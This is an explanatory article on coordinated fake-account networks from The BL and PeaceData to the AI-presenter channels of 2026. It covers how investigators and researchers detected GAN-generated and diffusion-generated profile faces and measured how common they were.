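According to Gleicher, Facebook's investigators traced the network to Epoch Media Group, the American parent company of The Epoch Times, and to people in Vietnam working for it. Facebook did not explain in the notice how the investigators made the connection.

Stephen Gregory, publisher of The Epoch Times, replied that his newspaper and The BL were unaffiliated. In a statement carried by KVIA, he said that a former employee had founded The BL and that it employed other former employees, but that this did not prove the organisations were connected. He called The BL a publication of Epoch Times Vietnam, which had left the group by October 2018. Emmons reports in *The Epoch Times denies responsibility for fake Facebook accounts* that the group itself said it had never been affiliated with The BL and did not support the alleged behaviour.

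Facebook answered that executives at The BL had been active administrators of Epoch Media Group pages as recently as the morning of the removal. Emmons, writing for the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, attributed this to a long delay in removing former employees from the pages. The delay could explain why they were still listed as administrators, but it is harder to reconcile with Facebook's description of them as active.

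Snopes had found other overlaps. Trung Vu, who ran The BL, had been chief executive of Epoch Times Vietnam and had registered one of The BL's servers in that company's name. He had supposedly left NTD, a television network also associated with Falun Gong, in 2017, but he used an NTD email address on corporate documents for The BL in January 2019. The BL's managing editor listed The Epoch Times as her current employer on LinkedIn.

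Gregory conceded the link to Epoch Times Vietnam in his statement, so the disagreement is about whether the Vietnamese company was still acting for the American group. The shared staff and page access make a complete separation hard to believe, but they do not show that anyone at Epoch Media Group ordered the fake accounts. Facebook left The Epoch Times's own pages online while it continued to investigate.

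### The Lion and Truthmedia

The BL's articles returned to Facebook after the ban through a site called The Lion, which was registered on 5 July 2020 and copied them without bylines. The article numbers and timestamps on the two sites were identical. Snopes found that one article, published two days after the site's creation, received more than 93,000 reactions, comments and shares on Facebook. The Lion's stories circulated in pro-Trump and conspiracy groups and on an existing network of far-right pages, so they could reach people without The BL's old groups. Snopes asked Facebook about the site on 4 August, and Facebook blocked links to it the next day.

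That month, Snopes (2020) also reported that Facebook had acted against Truthmedia, a related network that mainly published propaganda against the Chinese government, along with pro-Trump material. Facebook again said it had acted on "behavior, not content".

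## Influence networks from 2020 on

In late summer 2020, while The BL's articles were still reappearing on Facebook, the company removed two smaller networks that used GAN faces. It linked one to people in Russia and the other to people in China. The Russian network used the faces for named personas who had to deal with real people.

### PeaceData

PeaceData, a website that called itself a global news organisation, published left-wing articles in English and Arabic about war, corruption and abuses of power, mostly by Western governments. On 1 September 2020, Facebook announced that it had removed 13 accounts and two pages that promoted the site. Facebook linked them to people associated with the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian organisation that had run thousands of fake accounts between 2014 and 2017.

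The website and its accounts presented a small staff, including the editors-in-chief Jake Sullivan and Ali Ahmed Ghanem and the associate editors Alex Lacusta and Albert Popescu. Graphika's analysts studied the network before the removal. In *IRA Again*, Nimmo, François and colleagues concluded with high confidence that six of the staff had GAN-generated faces, which they had not seen known IRA-linked accounts use before. When they overlaid the six portraits, the eyes lined up. In the portraits of Popescu and Lacusta, the arms of the glasses also joined the frame differently on each side.

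These faces helped make the editors look like plausible employers. PeaceData advertised for writers on Twitter and on freelance job sites, and one advertisement offered $75 an article and asked for at least ten freelancers "with the lowest rates". The editors and writers agreed on the subject of each article. The writers ranged from freelancers with established portfolios to people publishing their first paid work. By August the site had more than 500 articles in English and over 200 in Arabic, many of them copied from other outlets.

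An applicant who looked up an editor could find the same persona on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. A stolen portrait would have been risky here, because journalists are more likely than most people to run a reverse image search, though a freelancer hoping for a first paid article may have cared more about the $75 than about the editor's photo. Hiring real writers also let the operators avoid the language errors that can expose a foreign operation, but those writers could later describe their dealings with it.

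The photos did not expose the operation. According to Facebook's *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020), the investigation began with information from the FBI about the network's activity elsewhere, and automated systems had already disabled some of the accounts. Other clues were that Lacusta tweeted only from Monday to Friday, within a shift of roughly eight hours, and that Sullivan had two Facebook friends, one of whom was Lacusta. Ghanem had 372, but some of these were apparently also fake, with stock photos or GAN faces.

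The two pages had about 14,000 followers, all but a little over 200 of them on the Arabic page. The Arabic figure is doubtful. On 19 May, a post on the Arabic page about French and Algerian energy talks got eight likes. The next day, a post with almost the same text got more than 9,600, which Graphika interpreted as an attempt at false amplification.

Lacusta shared articles with Facebook groups for democratic socialists and for voters who wanted to leave the Democratic Party, but most of the English posts got fewer than ten reactions. The pages were only three months old, so they might still have grown. Nimmo and colleagues thought the operation's greatest success, so far as it had one, was persuading unwitting authors to write for it.

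That July, Reuters' *Deepfake used to attack activist couple shows new disinformation frontier* (2020) had exposed a fake writer who deceived editors. Oliver Taylor, supposedly a student at the University of Birmingham, placed about half a dozen opinion articles and blog posts, some in the Jerusalem Post and the Times of Israel. In the newspaper The Algemeiner, he accused the London academic Mazen Masri and his wife of being "known terrorist sympathizers", which they deny. Masri thought Taylor's face "seemed off" and alerted Reuters. Six experts said the photo had the characteristics of a deepfake, and the university had no record of him. Reuters could not find out who was behind the persona. The articles drew very little engagement on social media, but the couple still had to ask for the accusation to be removed.

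### Operation Naval Gazing

On 22 September 2020, Facebook announced that it had removed 155 accounts, 11 pages, nine groups and six Instagram accounts that it linked to people in China's Fujian province. *Operation Naval Gazing* (Nimmo, Eib and Ronzaud, 2020) named the network after its fondness for the Chinese navy. The network started in late 2016 with posts about Taiwan. In early 2018 it began to support Rodrigo Duterte, then president of the Philippines, and to argue for Chinese influence in the region. In 2019 and 2020 it added a few fake Americans, who variously backed Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Pete Buttigieg.

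Rappler, a Philippine news site that the network had criticised, reported from Graphika's findings that the operators used a dozen GAN faces. If each face belonged to a different account, that is about 8% of the Facebook accounts. Other accounts had photos stolen from Instagram, Chinese social media and photo shoots, and two supposedly different women, Ann Perdue and Wendy Bowen, shared the same pictures. The operators used the GAN faces to disguise accounts that posted in groups, managed pages and commented on other people's posts. At least one of the faces belonged to a supposed American, though Graphika found most of the American accounts too rudimentary to amount to a persona.

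The analysts recognised the faces as GAN-generated by the usual flaws in ears, glasses, hair and backgrounds. Some pictures had stickers on them, perhaps to cover such flaws.

Facebook found the network while investigating suspicious activity in the region, even though the operators had used VPNs to hide their location. Some of the network's pages had already broken the rules on spam. Graphika noticed that the operators created accounts in small batches over a few days, and that accounts in a batch often had the same kind of profile picture or claimed the same location. A GAN face can therefore help connect the accounts in a batch, even though a reverse image search won't find a match for it.

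Facebook's *September 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) does not mention generated photos in its description of this network, so takedown notices are an incomplete record of where GAN faces appeared.

The pages had about 133,000 followers and the groups about 59,000 members. Most of this audience was interested in the Philippines. Two pages on the country had around 57,000 and 40,000 followers, and one group had more than 51,000 members. The American effort reached almost nobody, and the group for Buttigieg's supporters had only two members, both run by the operation. Graphika found no sign that the mainstream media or influential users picked up the network's posts.

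The GAN faces probably contributed little to the Philippine audience, since the operators had been building it for a year before such faces were easy to get. The fake Americans came later, when the faces were available, and still failed. This comparison is weak evidence, because American politics was also a far more crowded subject and the network had no following there.

In the same summer, another pro-Chinese network, which Graphika calls Spamouflage Dragon, began using clusters of GAN faces on YouTube and Twitter accounts while promoting clumsy English-language videos against American policy. In *Spamouflage Goes to America*, Nimmo, François and colleagues found no apparent engagement from authentic users. One channel, named Malcolm Daly but with a stock photo of a woman, had 472 views for 38 videos. In December 2020, Facebook removed an Argentine network of 663 Facebook and 388 Instagram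 accounts that mainly promoted a provincial security minister. DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets using AI-generated faces in Argentina* found GAN faces on hundreds of these accounts.

### How common the faces became

By December 2022, Meta was reporting that more than two-thirds of the influence operations it had removed that year used GAN profile pictures, according to LAist's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations*. This figure counts networks, so it gives little indication of how many accounts had such faces. Naval Gazing, with a dozen GAN faces, would count the same as a network that used them on every account.

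The share is also of a fairly small number of networks. Nimmo and Agranovich (2022), in *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements*, put Meta's total at just over 200 since 2017, and Facebook had passed 100 in August 2020, which suggests a few dozen a year.

According to The Record's *After more than 200 takedowns, Meta confirms covert online campaigns*, Meta added that the photos had not helped operators to evade detection, because its investigators looked for deceptive behaviour. This agrees with what Facebook had said about The BL, and the PeaceData and Naval Gazing cases fit it well. However, Meta could examine only the networks it had caught, so its figures would omit any network that GAN faces had helped to evade detection.

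Two studies published in 2024 measured the share of active Twitter accounts with GAN faces. Both drew their samples from a feed that gave researchers a random 1% of public tweets.

| | Yang and colleagues | *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* |
|---|---|---|
| Date of sample | 1 June 2023 | 7–15 March 2023 |
| Size of sample | 254,275 accounts | 14,989,385 profile pictures |
| Method | Eye-position score, then two human annotators | Face filter, then a trained classifier |
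| Judged to be GAN faces | 54 to 113 | 7,723 |
| Estimated share | 0.021% to 0.044% | 0.052% |

Yang and colleagues estimated that at least 8,500 to 17,900 accounts with GAN faces were active daily on Twitter. The estimate is based on about 40 million users who were active on a day in September 2022 for which other researchers had collected every tweet. The lower figure counts only pictures that both annotators thought highly likely to be GAN-generated, and the higher one adds those they thought likely.

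For *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, researchers took 10,000 pictures from ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com, set each as a Twitter profile photo and downloaded it again, so that their classifier could learn from pictures that Twitter had resized and compressed. They filtered out the 57% of sampled pictures in which the software found no face or only a small one, and ran the classifier on the rest. To choose a cut-off, they inspected the 1,000 pictures in a tenth of the sample that the classifier rated most likely to be fake. They estimated that the classifier missed about 3% of the generated faces and that 1.4% of the pictures it flagged were real.

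The two results are close, and the small gap may be partly because the larger sample excluded accounts with Twitter's default picture. Both studies probably undercounted in the same ways, though. Neither could include accounts that did not tweet, and both searched for the kind of face that StyleGAN produces, so the shares are best read as minimums.

Estimates also depend on when the sample is taken. About a fifth of the 7,723 accounts belonged to a single cluster, which posted strings of unrelated English words followed by a Chinese hashtag meaning "This is really useful". About 95% of the cluster's 1,579 accounts had exactly 106 followers. All but three were created between 16 and 20 February 2023, so a sample from January would have missed nearly all of them.

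Many of the accounts were not political. Common subjects in the larger study were giveaways, cryptocurrency and pornography, although some accounts posted about the war in Ukraine, Covid-19 or elections. Yang and colleagues describe 246 accounts that replied to people with fake screenshots of Elon Musk's posts to direct them to scam websites.

Nine months after the larger sample was taken, Twitter had suspended 52% of the accounts with GAN faces and 5% of a comparison group. A GAN face clearly did not protect an account from suspension. But the result does not show whether fake accounts with stolen photos would have lasted longer or shorter, because the comparison group consisted of ordinary accounts.

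### Why rare faces are hard to find

Suppose that 500 of a million profiles have GAN faces, which is close to the estimate from the larger study. A detector catches all 500 but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The number of false alarms is:

0.01 × (1,000,000 − 500) = 9,995

The detector therefore flags 10,495 profiles, fewer than one in twenty of which have GAN faces. A platform that suspended every flagged account would remove about twenty real users for each fake one. An error rate of 1% is a good laboratory result, and about what Farid reported for his reconstruction method.

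The Twitter classifier did much better. If 1.4% of its 7,723 matches were wrong, it wrongly flagged about 108 of 15 million pictures, or roughly seven per million. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could not classify 90 of the 1,000 pictures they inspected and left them out of the calculation.

Investigators can largely avoid the problem by starting from behaviour. If they have found 1,000 accounts posting the same links, and 300 of these have GAN faces, a detector with the same 1% error rate will wrongly flag only seven of the remaining 700. Most of the known networks came to light when somebody noticed the accounts for another reason and examined the photos afterwards.

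### The move to diffusion models

By late 2023, some operators were replacing GAN faces with pictures from diffusion models, which can generate an image from a written description. An operator can ask for a woman of fifty in an office, and the result can include her upper body, a convincing background and glasses with matching sides. Some programs can also produce several pictures of the same invented person, which was difficult with StyleGAN.

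DFRLab traced this change through several networks. Before the COP28 climate summit in the United Arab Emirates in late 2023, fake accounts on X (formerly Twitter) promoted the summit's president, Sultan Al Jaber. Some used GAN-generated faces. Others used pictures of women in front of landmarks, probably made with a newer generator. The compositions were so similar that the operators had apparently reused the same prompt. DFRLab's researchers tried a similar prompt on several popular generators and got comparable pictures.

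In Moldova, fake Facebook accounts bought advertisements against the pro-European government and for a pro-Russian party. Their portraits came from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. This identification of the generator is unusually secure because the operators left its watermark in the corner of each picture.

Researchers identified the third campaign in early 2024, and Meta and OpenAI later attributed it to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm. Press investigations found that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for it. One part of the campaign, aimed at Americans and Canadians, used GAN faces. In another operation, probably by the same group, more than 100 accounts had lifelike portraits from a diffusion model. Several of the men pictured appeared on more than one account with small differences, so DFRLab suspected the portraits came from Midjourney, which produces images in sets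 of four and can vary a single character.

The eye-alignment check does not work on pictures made by diffusion models, which can put a person anywhere in the frame. If the eyes do not line up across a set of pictures, the pictures are probably not unedited GAN faces, but they could still be AI-generated.

Investigators have had to look for other patterns. One is a nearly identical photo on another account, which may also lead to undiscovered accounts if the operator used the rest of the set. DFRLab also lists distorted hands, misspelled lettering, irregular fabric patterns, and faces with flawless skin under studio lighting. These signs are less reliable than eye positions were, because real people also pay for flattering portraits and developers have been correcting the errors in hands and lettering.

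### Recurring faces in 2026

A StyleGAN face was useful partly because each account could have a different one. By contrast, the same few invented people appeared repeatedly in a set of accounts that Graphika studied in May and June 2026. Sadek and Turner (2026), in *Pundit by Prompt*, describe more than 300 channels and accounts on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites. About half used AI-generated presenters, who commented on world affairs, finance and the price of gold and silver, mostly in videos. More than 140 YouTube channels instead carried deepfakes of real people, including the American television host Rachel Maddow.

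Much of the commentary was factual, but the channels repeatedly criticized the West and praised China. Graphika could not identify the operators or confirm that they were working together, and some may only have wanted advertising revenue. One presenter appeared on 154 channels, often enough for social media users to turn the character into a meme. YouTube had removed over 200 of the channels before Graphika published its findings in July.

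Most of the YouTube videos had a label saying the content was synthetic or altered. They still attracted views and subscribers, and some viewers left comments and questions for the presenters. It seems these viewers either did not notice the label or found the commentary worth watching whether or not the presenter was real.

Views and comments are evidence of attention, but they don't show that anyone changed their mind. DFRLab wrote in 2025 that it was not yet clear how people received AI-generated pictures, and that few cases had achieved a breakthrough. Some of the attention also comes from fake accounts. In June 2026, DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* described two separate influence operations that were commenting on the same Facebook pages of Philippine activists and a labour federation. Under one post, a fake profile had replied to another.
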